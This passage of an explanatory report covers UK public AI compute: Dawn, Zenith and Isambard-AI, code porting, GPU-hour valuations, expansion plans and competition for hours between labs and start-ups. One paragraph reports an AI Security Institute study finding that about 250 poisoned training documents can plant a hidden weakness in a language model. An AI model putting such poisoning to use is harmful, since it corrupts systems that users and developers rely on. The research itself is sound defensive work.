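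If every GPU ran all year, Dawn would supply about 9 million GPU hours, and one lab's 2 million would be 22% of that. The University of Cambridge's *Running jobs on DAWN* provisionally limits each user to 64 GPUs at a time and each job to 36 hours. Dozens of researchers running small experiments could work within those limits, but a training run on several hundred GPUs would need an exception.

### What it costs to move code from Nvidia to Intel

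Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its own GPUs, which does not work on Intel's. Many researchers never write CUDA themselves but use PyTorch, a free toolkit that turns Python code into instructions for the GPU. Intel supplies an extension that lets PyTorch use its chips, and the University of Cambridge tells Dawn's users that adapting their code "only takes a few lines". The university's *RSECon25 Dawn Workshop*, held in September 2025 for up to 40 people, helped newcomers write programs that run on both Nvidia and Intel chips.

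Teams that have written their own CUDA routines have much more work to do, because they have to rewrite them, for example in SYCL, an open standard that works on several makers' chips. People inventing new kinds of model often write such routines to make an unusual calculation fast. Codeplay's *Hosting the DiRAC Hackathon* (2024) describes a three-day event at which each team had a Dawn server and help from specialists. The teams mainly aimed to move their code to SYCL and run a basic part of it on the Intel GPUs. Codeplay, a software company that Intel owns, reported significant progress. But several of the projects were scientific simulations, and a basic version produced in three days with expert help is still far from a fast training program.

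Code can also start up on the new chips and then go wrong. *Porting a Climate Emulator to Aurora*, by a developer writing as rajeeja, lists possible problems on Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel GPUs of the same family. Some programs call functions that exist only in CUDA. On multi-node jobs, PyTorch may not pick up the settings it needs from the software that launches it. Mixed-precision settings, which use less exact numbers for part of the calculation, can be reasonable on one maker's chips and unsafe on another's. That last problem is the worst for research, because an experiment can finish and give a misleading result. A careful team would repeat some experiments on both kinds of chip, which uses GPU hours as well as staff time.

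A fair guess is that adapting the code would take a few days for a standard PyTorch project and weeks or months for a lab with a lot of its own GPU code. The lab would then have to maintain both versions.

### The £36 million upgrade

The UK government announced the upgrade on 26 January in *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). Ministers promised to increase the AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring for £36 million. Cambridge switched supplier and installed AMD MI355X GPUs in Dell servers.

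Zenith is in practice a separate machine from Dawn, with its own login, and the University of Cambridge lists both as part of the AIRR. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* calls Zenith the upgraded version of Dawn.

Zenith was slightly late. The University of Cambridge held an official launch in June, where a scientist from the Alan Turing Institute described retraining a sea ice forecasting system on it. Early access for users began in August, according to the university's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. The August start probably explains why the official guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, still listed only Dawn's Intel chips at Cambridge when it was updated on 4 June. Zenith is now open to projects that the national funders have approved, but it is still an early service.

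The January announcement did not give the number of GPUs, but the TOP500 entry for Cambridge's AMD system makes it possible to work it out. The entry gives 156,672 cores, a total that includes the compute units inside each GPU. A Zenith node has 128 processor cores and eight GPUs, and each MI355X has 256 compute units. That gives

156,672 ÷ (128 + 8 × 256) = 72 nodes, or 576 GPUs.

| | Dawn | Zenith |
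|---|---|---|
| GPU | Intel Max 1550 | AMD MI355X |
| Number of GPUs | 1,024 | 576 (calculated) |
| Memory per GPU | 128 GB | 288 GB |
| TOP500 test score | 19.46 petaFLOPS | 34.77 petaFLOPS |
| GPU hours in a full year | 9.0 million | 5.0 million |
| One lab's 2 million hours | 22% | 40% |

Whether Zenith is six times as powerful as Dawn depends on the measure, which the government did not specify. On the TOP500 test, Zenith is 1.8 times as fast. At the 16-bit precision common in training, it is about 1.7 times as fast by the makers' ratings, so a lab that trains in 16-bit should expect much less than a sixfold gain. Zenith's AMD chips can also work with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which Dawn's Intel chips can't, and comparing those speeds with Dawn's 16-bit speed gives a ratio of between three and seven.

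AIRR users may not get all of Zenith. Part of its funding came from the National Compute Resource, a separate UKRI programme for general science, and Cambridge's guide does not explain how the two programmes divide the machine. Sunrise, a system at Culham in Oxfordshire, has its own entry on the TOP500 list with the same score as Zenith. It is for fusion research and adds nothing to the AIRR.

Zenith counts its use in GPU hours, as Dawn does, and each GPU comes with an eighth of its node's processor cores. AMD rates Zenith's MI355X GPUs at about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, two and a half times the H100's speed, so on paper 2 million hours on Zenith provide as much computing as 5 million on Isambard-AI. The MI355X also has three times as much memory as Isambard-AI's GPUs. UKRI offered "the equivalent of" 2 million hours, which may allow it to convert between chips, but the call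 gave no conversion rate.

Moving to AMD is also easier than moving to Intel. PyTorch uses the same names for AMD's GPUs as for Nvidia's, so code written for Nvidia "generally runs unchanged", according to Cambridge. But PyTorch's usual launcher fails on Zenith when a job runs on more than one node, so researchers have to use one of two alternatives. Any routines written directly in CUDA also still need converting.

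### Which machine the two labs use

BOLD's first 3 million hours are on Isambard-AI, according to its advert for fellows. UKRI's funding call didn't name a machine, and it isn't known which one SOFAIR uses or whether either lab also has time at Cambridge.

SOFAIR will probably use Isambard-AI too. The AIRR normally sends approved projects to Bristol or Cambridge based on "suitability and availability", according to the University of Cambridge, and 2 million hours a year would take up about 4% of Isambard-AI, a much smaller share than of Dawn or Zenith. In UKRI's *AI open access call* of summer 2026, projects could ask for up to 1.4 million GPU hours, but only on Isambard-AI.

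BOLD may have more use for Zenith later. The lab's planned agreement with AMD covers software optimisation as well as compute (Sencicle, 2026, *AMD supports frontier AI research with University of Oxford*). If that work goes ahead, BOLD will have code tuned for AMD chips, which Zenith also uses.

### The pledge to expand the AIRR twentyfold

If both labs pass the stage gate, their research grants will run until about spring 2032. By then the AIRR should be far larger. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT promised to raise the AIRR's capacity from 21 AI exaFLOPS to 420 by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. It planned to use new supercomputers, rented cloud services and partnerships in which private companies might design, build and operate the machines.

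The labs have no automatic claim on the extra capacity, because UKRI offered them a fixed number of hours. A bigger AIRR would mainly make it easier for UKRI to provide those hours while serving other users. It could also bring BOLD closer to the 5,000 H100-equivalents it hopes for, if the government increased BOLD's award.

The cloud capacity could arrive soonest because it needs no new building. When UKRI published its AI strategy in February 2026, it put the cost at up to £250 million, which the government had already announced in July 2025. It gave no supplier or start date. Cloud services would suit a lab that runs hundreds of small experiments, but they would be less useful for a large training run unless UKRI rented a block of closely connected GPUs.

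Zenith is the main addition so far. Its 576 GPUs add about 5.8 exaFLOPS, measured the same way as Isambard-AI's 21. That brings the total to 27 exaFLOPS, or 6% of the target.

The budget also looks tight. Isambard-AI cost £225 million for 21 exaFLOPS, or nearly £11 million per exaFLOPS. Zenith cost at least £6 million per exaFLOPS, and more if the £36 million doesn't include the National Compute Resource's share. If the total is close to £1 billion, the remaining expansion has to cost roughly £2.5 million per exaFLOPS. Prices have been falling, so this isn't impossible, but they would have to drop to less than half of Zenith's level within a few years. DSIT did not fix the precision of an "AI exaFLOPS" in the roadmap, and Nvidia's recent chips have about twice the rated speed in 4-bit that they have in 8-bit. The government could therefore report much faster progress towards the target by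 switching to 4-bit ratings, without giving researchers twice as much useful training capacity.

Bristol has a strong case for hosting the larger successor that Isambard-AI's operators want, because it already runs the country's biggest public AI machine and has experience of building one quickly. But the successor would need more than the 5 megawatts available at the present site.

### The Edinburgh national supercomputer

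Edinburgh is to get a national supercomputer costing up to £750 million, but it is not part of the AIRR. DSIT budgeted for it separately from the AIRR's £1 billion. It is meant to replace ARCHER2, which is used for scientific simulations such as climate models. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords in February 2026, described the AIRR as two supercomputers, Dawn and Isambard-AI.

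The new machine could still be useful to the labs, since DSIT intends it for AI as well as simulation and expected it to be powerful enough to rank among the world's top five in 2025. Researchers at BOLD or SOFAIR might apply for time on it, but UKRI has promised them GPU hours only on the AIRR.

In July 2025 DSIT expected ARCHER2's replacement to come online in 2027, but EPCC (2026), the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, now expects service to begin in the first quarter of 2028. EPCC launched the procurement at the end of July 2026 and hopes to announce the winner in early 2027, so nobody yet knows which GPUs the machine will have. ARCHER2 closed in November 2026, more than a year before the new machine is due. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, wrote that UKRI had "inexplicably" decided on this. Some of ARCHER2's users will presumably look for time elsewhere, and those whose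 programs run on GPUs may turn to the machines that the labs use.

### The 2024 cancellation and later delays

In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour shelved £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for an earlier expansion of the AIRR. The Conservatives had announced both projects, but Labour said they had never set the money aside, and the two parties argued about this for a long time. Isambard-AI went ahead because its funding was already in place.

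Five months later the same Labour government announced the twentyfold expansion, and in June 2025 it restored most of the Edinburgh money. The current pledge is more secure than the shelved one because it is part of a multi-year spending plan. However, DSIT expected annual investment to rise gradually and not pass £300 million until 2029. A general election is due by August of that year, so a new government could inherit the most expensive part of the programme, as Labour did in 2024.

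Most of the funded projects have arrived late. When Dawn launched, Calleja hoped for a second phase in 2024 with ten times the performance, "if taken forward", according to Data Centre Solutions' *Intel, Dell power UK’s fastest AI Supercomputer*. Cambridge got Zenith two years later than he had hoped, with a smaller promised increase. Isambard-AI opened about half a year behind its operators' schedule. These delays are modest for public infrastructure, and Salmon reported that London Economics called the speed at which the first AIRR machines were set up "remarkable". Ministers ordering machines too late is a bigger risk to the twentyfold target than slow building. A large system takes a year or two to buy and install, so ministers need to place most of the orders by about 2028.

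### Electricity

At Isambard-AI's efficiency, the 399 exaFLOPS that had still to be added as of July 2025 would need about 95 megawatts, or about 32 megawatts if newer chips do three times as much work per watt. The lower figure is small nationally, since DSIT forecast that the UK would need at least 6,000 megawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030. But it is more than six times the supply at Bristol's site, and a new grid connection can take years.

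Edinburgh has largely solved this problem. The university installed a 30-megavolt-ampere supply in 2020, enough for roughly 30 megawatts, and EPCC is extending a computer room so that the new machine can draw 24 megawatts. That work was on schedule in autumn 2026.

Private developers have had more trouble. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) describes a data centre that a British start-up plans to open with 50 megawatts and eventually expand to 90. The data centre is not part of the AIRR, so its delay does not reduce the labs' computing hours. It matters for the AIRR's expansion because DSIT wants private partners and cloud companies to supply part of the new capacity, and they also need grid connections.

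## What the hours are worth in pounds

The UK government valued the lab's computer time at "tens of millions of pounds" in March 2026 but did not show how it had worked that out. If the phrase means at least £20 million, it is fair for a lab that receives 12 million GPU hours over six years and would otherwise rent them, which would cost between £25 million and £32 million at late-2026 prices. The state can supply the same hours for about £17 million, and a customer with a five-year contract might pay slightly less. If SOFAIR and BOLD each get 12 million hours, these costs double and all exceed £20 million.

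### What it costs to rent the same chips

Isambard-AI's GPUs are H100s, which many companies rent out by the hour. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual deals with specialist GPU rental companies was $2.74 per GPU hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers. At $1.33 to the pound, the two prices are £2.06 and £2.65. The lower one is probably the better guide, because a customer who wanted millions of hours would negotiate.

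Twelve million hours are worth £12 million at £1 an hour, £24 million at £2 and £36 million at £3. At the same prices, 24 million hours are worth £24 million, £48 million and £72 million.

Neither October price is for the GH200 superchip used in Isambard-AI. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists the GH200 from $2.29 an hour (£1.72), but that seems to be the cheapest listing. The site's equivalent figure for the H100 is 16 cents, far below the going rate.

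Longer contracts are cheaper per hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, the month of the announcement. At that price 12 million hours would cost £21 million, so the government's phrase was only just accurate for a single lab. Five months earlier the price was $1.70, which would have made the total £15 million.

The lab's offer covers six years, so a five-year contract is a closer match. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that an H100 on a five-year contract costs about 60% as much per hour as on a one-month contract. Applying that ratio to the October deals gives £1.23 an hour, or £15 million for 12 million hours. This figure is rough because the October index doesn't measure one-month contracts, and Ornn's long-term prices are its analysts' estimates, not offers a customer could accept.

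The rental price also leaves out some differences in quality. According to SemiAnalysis, GPUs of every type rented without a contract were sold out in early 2026, so a guaranteed supply was itself valuable. But a company renting reserved GPUs doesn't have to queue for them, restart its program every 24 hours or make way for a government project.

### What the hours cost the state

The government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI. If the machine lasts five years and every GPU is always in use, the cost per GPU hour is

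£225 million ÷ (47.7 million × 5) ≈ £0.94.

Five years is a reasonable assumption, since the ARCHER2 supercomputer opened in 2021 and closed in November 2026. Over seven years the figure would be £0.67.

The site's electricity bill does not appear to have been published, but its 5-megawatt limit gives a maximum. Drawing 5 megawatts all year uses 43.8 million kilowatt-hours, which at an assumed 25p each costs £11 million, or 23p per GPU hour. A government evidence paper, DSIT (2025), implies a higher figure. It describes 0.2 gigawatts as 20 times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn, which would put the two machines at 10 megawatts and about 39p per GPU hour. The 10 megawatts looks generously rounded up, because Dawn is much smaller than Isambard-AI.

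Staff make less difference. A team of 50 costing £80,000 each, which is a guess, would add £4 million a year, or 8p per GPU hour.

These figures add up to £1.25 an hour. Isambard-AI runs at a little over 90% of capacity, so dividing by 0.9 gives a cost of £1.39 for each hour used, or £17 million for 12 million hours. Interest on the £225 million might add another 10p an hour.

The £350 million that the government is putting into the two original machines by 2030 offers a check on this. If Isambard-AI runs for five years and Dawn for six, they will supply about 292 million GPU hours. That works out at £1.20 per GPU hour if the machines are fully used, or £1.33 if they are used 90% of the time. The £350 million probably includes running costs, since it is £100 million more than the investment in the programme's first stage.

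| Basis | Per GPU hour | 12 million hours | 24 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year contract (rough estimate) | £1.23 | £15m | £29m |
| Cost to the state | £1.39 | £17m | £33m |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | £1.76 | £21m | £42m |
| Actual deals, October 2026 | £2.06 | £25m | £49m |
| Advertised price, October 2026 | £2.65 | £32m | £64m |

The state's cost is below most rental prices, as you would expect, since a rental company needs a profit and has to cover the hours when nobody rents its chips. Bristol also got a good price. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per GPU, including processors, network and storage, while DSIT's evidence paper says that an H100 alone can cost up to £36,000.

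The government has already spent the £225 million, so the labs' hours require little new money. The main loss is the research that other people can't do because the machine is nearly full. Olson asked Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the Bristol centre, why it doesn't charge a fee when demand is so high. He answered that some socially valuable projects would have to give way if it did.

### How the value could change by 2032

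The labs' research grants could run until about spring 2032, when the H100 will be ten years old. According to DSIT's evidence paper, AI chip performance has improved by 31% a year. At that pace, a new chip in 2032 would do about five times as much work in an hour as a new chip today. If the value of an H100 hour fell at the same rate from £2.06, 12 million hours spread evenly over six years would be worth £14 million, close to the estimate for a five-year contract.

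Recently, though, H100 prices have been rising. Ornn's hourly price rose 22% in a month, to $3.28 in early September, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips had gone back to the H100. One of those newer chips, the B200, cost $6.75 an hour at the time. By late November it cost $9.52, and the H100 had risen again that week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices this volatile could make the October valuation wrong by several million pounds within a month or two.

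Ornn argues that owners of older chips will keep earning money from them for years because so many companies now run open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on the cheapest hardware available. Its best evidence is the A100, the H100's predecessor. Between March and September 2026, the share of A100s on the market that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, and the price rose by 20% even though supply had grown. Generating text with one open-weight model cost less than half as much on a fully used A100 as on an H100. Ornn acknowledges it hasn't shown that open-weight models caused the A100's recovery. It also sells price data on this market, so it benefits from interest in the market.

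A high rental price wouldn't necessarily make the hours useful for research. In 2032 companies might still pay £1 an hour for an H100 to run a chatbot, even if the models other researchers are studying are too large for its memory.

The labs would avoid much of this loss if they could move their hours to newer machines. UKRI's call doesn't specify whether the grant is a fixed number of hours or a fixed amount of computation, but the Gateway awards suggest a fixed number of hours. UKRI offers Gateway users up to 10,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI and Zenith, with no conversion rate for Zenith's faster chips. On the same terms, a lab would gain a lot by moving all its work to Zenith. At GPUTable's lowest price for Zenith's type of chip, $4.50 (£3.38) an hour, 12 million hours would be worth about £40 million. If UKRI fixes the amount of computation instead, a lab that moved would get fewer hours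 and wouldn't make this gain.

UKRI may have to settle this before the grants end. Isambard-AI will be five years old in July 2030, almost two years before the labs' research funding runs out. If it closes then, the remaining hours will have to come from another machine.

### How the hours compare with the cash

The original offer to a single lab was up to £40 million in cash, and 12 million GPU hours would add £15 million to £32 million. The two labs now share up to £60 million in cash. If each lab gets 12 million hours, their combined compute is worth £29 million to £64 million, which could match the cash. If they share 12 million hours, each lab's half is worth £7 million to £16 million.

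Compute makes up a larger part of the award at the start. At £2.06 an hour, the 3 million hours that came with the first research grant are worth £6.2 million, slightly more than the £6 million EPSRC pays towards the research. The university also doesn't seem to pay for the hours, though it has to contribute up to £1.5 million of its own on top of EPSRC's £6 million.

But a lab can't pay anyone with GPU hours. EPSRC's cash covers postdoctoral researchers, software engineers, data scientists and travel, and a new lab needs people before it can make good use of a supercomputer. At the October price, one year's 2 million hours are worth £4.1 million, which in cash would cover the minimum stipend and fees of 38 doctoral students for four years.

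The hours also expire. Projects in the *AI open access call* have 6 or 12 months to use theirs. A lab that hires slowly may lose some of its allocation, and it probably can't save hours for a better future machine.

A lab can use the hours only on the AIRR, not on a cloud service with newer chips or towards a server of its own. The rental price is therefore close to the most the hours could be worth to a lab. If they were given £25 million in cash instead, most lab directors would probably buy some compute and spend the rest on hiring more people.

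### The estimate of £6 for every £1

In November 2026 BIST published the *UK AI compute benefits realisation report* on the economic return from the UK's AI compute investments in general. Its central estimate is a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending, according to Salmon, who does not describe the method or the range around that figure. The study probably came out of a £214,000 contract that DSIT gave London Economics to develop a way of measuring the benefits of AI compute (DSIT, 2025). The contract ran until the end of March 2026.

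The figure is in line with similar work. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026), which UKRI commissioned, found benefits of more than £4.2 billion over five years, or £8.30 for every £1 of public funding. Such returns normally measure gains to the whole economy, only part of which reaches the Treasury as tax. When the UK government assesses public research spending, it counts higher productivity, the private research that public money prompts and the benefits of that private research. These include gains to people and companies that didn't do the research, known as spillovers, which are hard to trace to a particular machine.

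The value of the hours depends heavily on what users would have done without a public supercomputer. In a May 2026 survey that Olson cites, 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they were doing work that they couldn't have done without free access. People who use a free service have a reason to say so, so the figure may be too high. If a study relied on that 87% and the true share were 60%, an estimated return of £6 would fall to about £4.

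Valuing one lab's hours at about £100 million, six times their £17 million cost, would misuse the £6 estimate. The estimate is an average for all AI compute, and about a quarter of Isambard-AI's time goes to companies, whose work may pay off within a few years. Most of the labs' high-risk ideas will probably earn nothing, but a rare success could be worth far more than six times its cost. UKRI also wants the labs to make their data and code as open as possible, so foreign companies could collect much of the return.

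## Who else uses the same machines

Isambard-AI is nearly full, so most of the hours that UKRI gives to SOFAIR and BOLD would otherwise go to other users. More than 4,000 people used the machine for around 1,000 projects in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Academic research gets most of the time, usually in awards that last a few months. The largest competing demand comes from start-ups that apply through Sovereign AI, the government's £500 million fund for British AI companies. Within three months, these start-ups had asked for more GPU hours than Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

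### Size, length and certainty

The table compares the new lab's offer with the other routes to AIRR access. The yearly rate is what the largest award would total if it continued for a full year.

| Route | GPU hours per award | Time to use them | Largest award, yearly rate | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab grant | 2 million a year | 6 years | 2 million | One competition, then the stage gate |
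| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 40,000 | Short staff review, with a draw if needed |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 80,000 | Small and medium-sized firms only, no closing date |
| Innovator (closed) | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 300,000 | Two expert reviewers |
| AI for Science (closed) | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | 2 million | Two expert reviewers, then partly a draw |
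| Open access 2026 (closed) | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 1.4 to 2.8 million | Applicants review each other, then partly a draw |

The labs' rate of use is not unusual. A project with the largest AI for Science award could use 1 million hours in six months, a pace of 2 million a year. Unlike such a project, the labs can expect to keep up that pace for six years.

Very few projects can have won the largest awards. UKRI budgeted 8 million hours for the AI for Science call and another 8 million for the open access call, according to its *AIRR compute opportunity*. At each call's maximum award, eight projects would have used up the first budget and six would have exceeded the second.

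The open calls are also much less certain, even for strong applicants. In both, UKRI sorts proposals into three tiers and gives hours to the top tier first. If applicants in that tier request more hours than the budget allows, UKRI can draw lots. It can also draw lots to allocate any remaining hours in the middle tier. In the *AI open access call*, each applicant had to review up to five other proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline was disqualified. To discourage applicants from marking down competitors, UKRI put reviewers in separate pools so that the scores they gave didn't affect their own ranking.

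Gateway is the easiest way to get access. UKRI aims to allocate hours once a fortnight, but here too it limits the amount according to how busy the machines are (*Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). First-time users have priority. A project that has used over 90% of its hours can ask once for 50% more, if it has enough time left.

A lab that studies AI itself would have been a slightly awkward fit for the two larger calls, because five of the six priority areas are fields that use AI as a tool, such as fusion energy and medical research. New algorithms count only under the sixth, AI for scientific discovery. But UKRI doesn't limit how many applications one university can submit, so members of the two labs can apparently compete for hours on top of their grant.

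Much like the labs, the winners of both calls also have to accept that UKRI and the government may pause their work for high-priority projects or urgent national needs. UKRI does not say in either call whether the labs' own work would count as high priority. If it does, other users' work could be paused to make room for it.

### What other projects do with their hours

The University of Bristol has published how many computing hours some of its users' projects used. It chose these projects as success stories, so they may not be typical, but they give a sense of what other projects could do with 2 million hours.

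- A team from Manchester and UCL used 50,000 GPU hours to build over 600 financial forecasting models, with data from 94 countries. Their specialised models beat general-purpose ones.
- Dima Damen's group at Bristol has used 180,000 hours to train models on video filmed from a person's own point of view. One aim is to prompt people with dementia when they forget the next step of a task.
- UK-LLM, a UCL project that builds language models for Welsh, Cornish and other British languages, has used more than 500,000.
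- Prima Mente, a start-up that develops blood tests for Alzheimer's disease, got access to 1 million through Sovereign AI.

One lab's yearly allowance would therefore cover 40 projects like the financial one, or nearly four the size of UK-LLM.

The AI Security Institute also uses the machines and has its own guaranteed access. With Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, it tested how much harmful text an attacker would need to slip into a language model's training data to plant a hidden weakness. About 250 documents were enough, and the size of the model made little difference.

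### How much of the AIRR goes to start-ups

Sovereign AI has its own share of the AIRR and chooses the companies that use it. It offers start-ups up to 1 million GPU hours each and judges applicants on their importance to the UK, technical quality, growth plans and need for compute, according to its *Procurement* page. DSIT named the first six companies in April 2026, in the press release *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. They included Prima Mente and Cosine, which is training a language model for banks, defence firms and other regulated businesses.

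Sovereign AI also agreed a right of first refusal with several of the six companies, which lets it take up a future investment before others can. If one of those companies does well, the state could make money from the hours it gave away, whereas UKRI's awards to academics offer no such chance.

Sovereign AI reported in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that by June it had received over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI could supply 47.7 million in a year if it ran without stopping. This comparison makes the shortage look a little worse than it is, because the hours were free to the start-ups, some applications were presumably weak, and Sovereign AI did not say over what period the companies wanted to use the hours. But the average request was about 335,000 hours, a third of the maximum, so most founders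 were not asking for as much as they could get.

In the same announcement, Sovereign AI doubled the compute available to its start-ups, but it didn't give the number of hours before or after. Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a blog post about the April awards, reports that the first six companies got over 3 million hours between them. If that was the whole original share, doubling it gives about 6 million. According to Olson, a quarter of Isambard-AI's time goes to companies. With the machine 90% full, that gives an upper estimate of nearly 11 million hours a year, though some of those hours must belong to firms that came in through UKRI's routes.

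So the start-ups' share is probably between 6 million and 11 million hours a year, but it could be larger. In April DSIT expected Sovereign AI to allocate compute "worth tens of millions of pounds" during the year, and £20 million would rent almost 10 million H100 hours at October's prices. DSIT gave that estimate before the doubling, which Olson's figure may not fully reflect. By any of these estimates, the start-ups have more time than SOFAIR and BOLD, which would get 4 million hours a year between them if each receives the full offer.

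The government has started to send some smaller companies to commercial cloud services instead. Under the *Cloud access call* (2026), a pilot that took applications for one week in July, it planned to give about 20 of them up to £400,000 each in credits. At October's prices, each award would pay for up to 190,000 H100 hours, and the whole pilot for nearly 4 million.

### How full the machines are

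London Economics found in its *Baseline evaluation of the AI Research Resource* (2026) that the AIRR had enough capacity for its users. The £265,000 contract for the evaluation ran from February 2025 to the end of March 2026. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, the evaluation was meant to assess whether the AIRR had improved access to compute, and whether this had led to more scientific output, a more skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI.

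Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions, according to Salmon. In a London Economics survey of users, the vast majority said the benefits outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access, and around two-fifths said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. The survey covered only people who had been given access, so it can't show how much research UKRI turned away.

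The machine's operators describe much stronger demand. Every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. Olson reports that applicants have sometimes asked for ten times the available hours.

The two accounts are compatible. UKRI sets the budget for a call before it knows how many people will apply, so it can reject good proposals while GPUs stand idle. The evaluation also could have covered at most about the first eight months of Isambard-AI's full service. In *AIRRPORT*, a February 2026 presentation, the Bristol centre's chief technology officer counted about 2,000 users through the AIRR's application site (Alam, 2026). The university's total five months later was about twice that, though it may include people who arrived by other routes. London Economics linked the early signs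 of strain particularly to Sovereign AI's allocations.

To prevent long queues, the operators now leave less than a tenth of Isambard-AI free, which is under 4.8 million hours a year. The two labs could use most of that on their own, so in practice much of their time has to be taken from other users.

At 90% use the machine supplies about 43 million hours a year. A rough division for the year from autumn 2026 looks like this:

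| User | GPU hours a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 11 million | 25% |
| Open access call | Up to 8 million | 19% |
| SOFAIR and BOLD, if each gets the full offer | 4 million | 9% |
| University of Bristol's own allocation | About 2 million | 5% |
| Everyone else, including Gateway users and the AI Security Institute | About 18 million | 42% |

About three quarters of the time, or 32 million hours, goes to academic research. The split is approximate because companies can also win time in the open access call, so some hours may be counted twice. The labs would take an eighth of the academic hours, or a sixteenth if they have to share the original 2 million.

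### The forecast of national demand

Technopolis expects competition to get much worse. Salmon reports that Technopolis estimated the UK's demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year now, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Part of the evidence came from a survey by Technopolis and London Economics, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, which asked people what computing they use now and expect to need.

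The estimate for today is hard to believe if it covers only chips in the UK, because it would take between 3.8 million and 4.6 million H100s running all year. Google DeepMind, which is based in London and is one of the world's largest users of AI chips, had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Salmon does not say whether Technopolis counted everything that British-based organisations use worldwide. If it did, DeepMind alone could account for between a fifth and two thirds of the total.

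The published estimate of 33 billion hours also conflicts with Technopolis's finding that national programmes meet about 15% of demand. Fifteen per cent of that estimate is 5 billion hours, more than 100 times what Isambard-AI, the UK's largest public machine, can supply in a year. Isambard-AI and Dawn together supply around 50 million H100 hours a year. If that were 15% of demand, total demand would be about 330 million hours, a hundredth of the published estimate.

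The most likely explanation is that the two numbers measure different things. The 15% may be a share of survey respondents' usage, which would leave out most of the largest companies' usage, while the billions of hours may include that usage. Alternatively, the unit may be wrong.

Electricity supply limits how much of the 2031 forecast can be met. At Isambard-AI's power use per chip, the forecast 1.1 trillion hours would need about 115,000 megawatts. Even if chips do five times as much work per watt by then, they would still need about 23,000 megawatts, nearly four times the minimum that DSIT thought the UK's AI data centres would need by 2030.

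The growth rate is more useful than the totals, because an error in the unit would affect both years equally. Technopolis expects demand to grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031. If that is right, the AIRR will meet less of the country's demand than it does today, as a proportion, even after its planned twentyfold expansion, and UKRI will have to turn away a larger share of applicants.

### Reserved hours or open competition

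In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT planned to direct compute towards the research and innovation it expects to matter most to the country. Reserving a block of compute for the labs follows from that policy. The high-risk research UKRI wants from them rarely produces much within six months, and a lab that had to enter a new draw every half-year would find it hard to plan a series of experiments or take on doctoral students. Sovereign AI makes a similar argument for its start-ups, saying that access to compute can decide whether a company leads or falls behind.

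Supporters of wide access argue that many fields now need the machines. Technopolis called AI "a cross-disciplinary tool, not a specialist one", and expected demand to spread across many subjects. It analysed five years of academic publications and found the fastest growth in the arts and humanities, at over 200%, although such a rise is easier from a low starting point. The University of Bristol says it plans to keep expanding access. Regular competition also lets UKRI move compute hours to the groups producing the best work, whereas the labs, once past the stage gate, do not have to compete for compute again for up to five years.

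The two sides mainly disagree about whether a steady supply of compute makes a research group more productive than repeated competition would, and neither has much evidence. The effect on other users is easier to estimate. Four million hours a year is half the budget of the open access call, or enough for 80 projects of 50,000 hours each. That is a serious loss for the people who would have won those hours, but it is less than a tenth of the machine's capacity and probably less than start-ups have.

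The loss can also be smaller than the nominal figure. UKRI has promised the labs hours, not particular GPUs, so other users' jobs can run on the same chips when a lab isn't using them. This works only if UKRI awards slightly more hours than the machine can supply, expecting some users to use less than their full award. If all of them use their full award, demand will exceed the machine's capacity.

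Guaranteeing the labs compute seems reasonable, but a smaller guarantee might work nearly as well. UKRI could promise each lab enough for its everyday experiments, perhaps 1 million hours a year, and let it compete for larger runs in the open calls, where a single award can already exceed that amount. The labs would still have the certainty they need to hire people, and their largest runs would be judged by the same criteria as everyone else's.

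The arrangement may soon be examined by the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, which has opened an inquiry into the future of the UK's computing infrastructure, including access, data centres and electricity, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026). Compute will probably be scarcest before 2030, when a new £750 million supercomputer, separate from the one planned for Edinburgh, is due to join the AIRR, according to Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*. By then the labs will have used more than half of their six years.

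## How the offer compares with the compute of private AI companies

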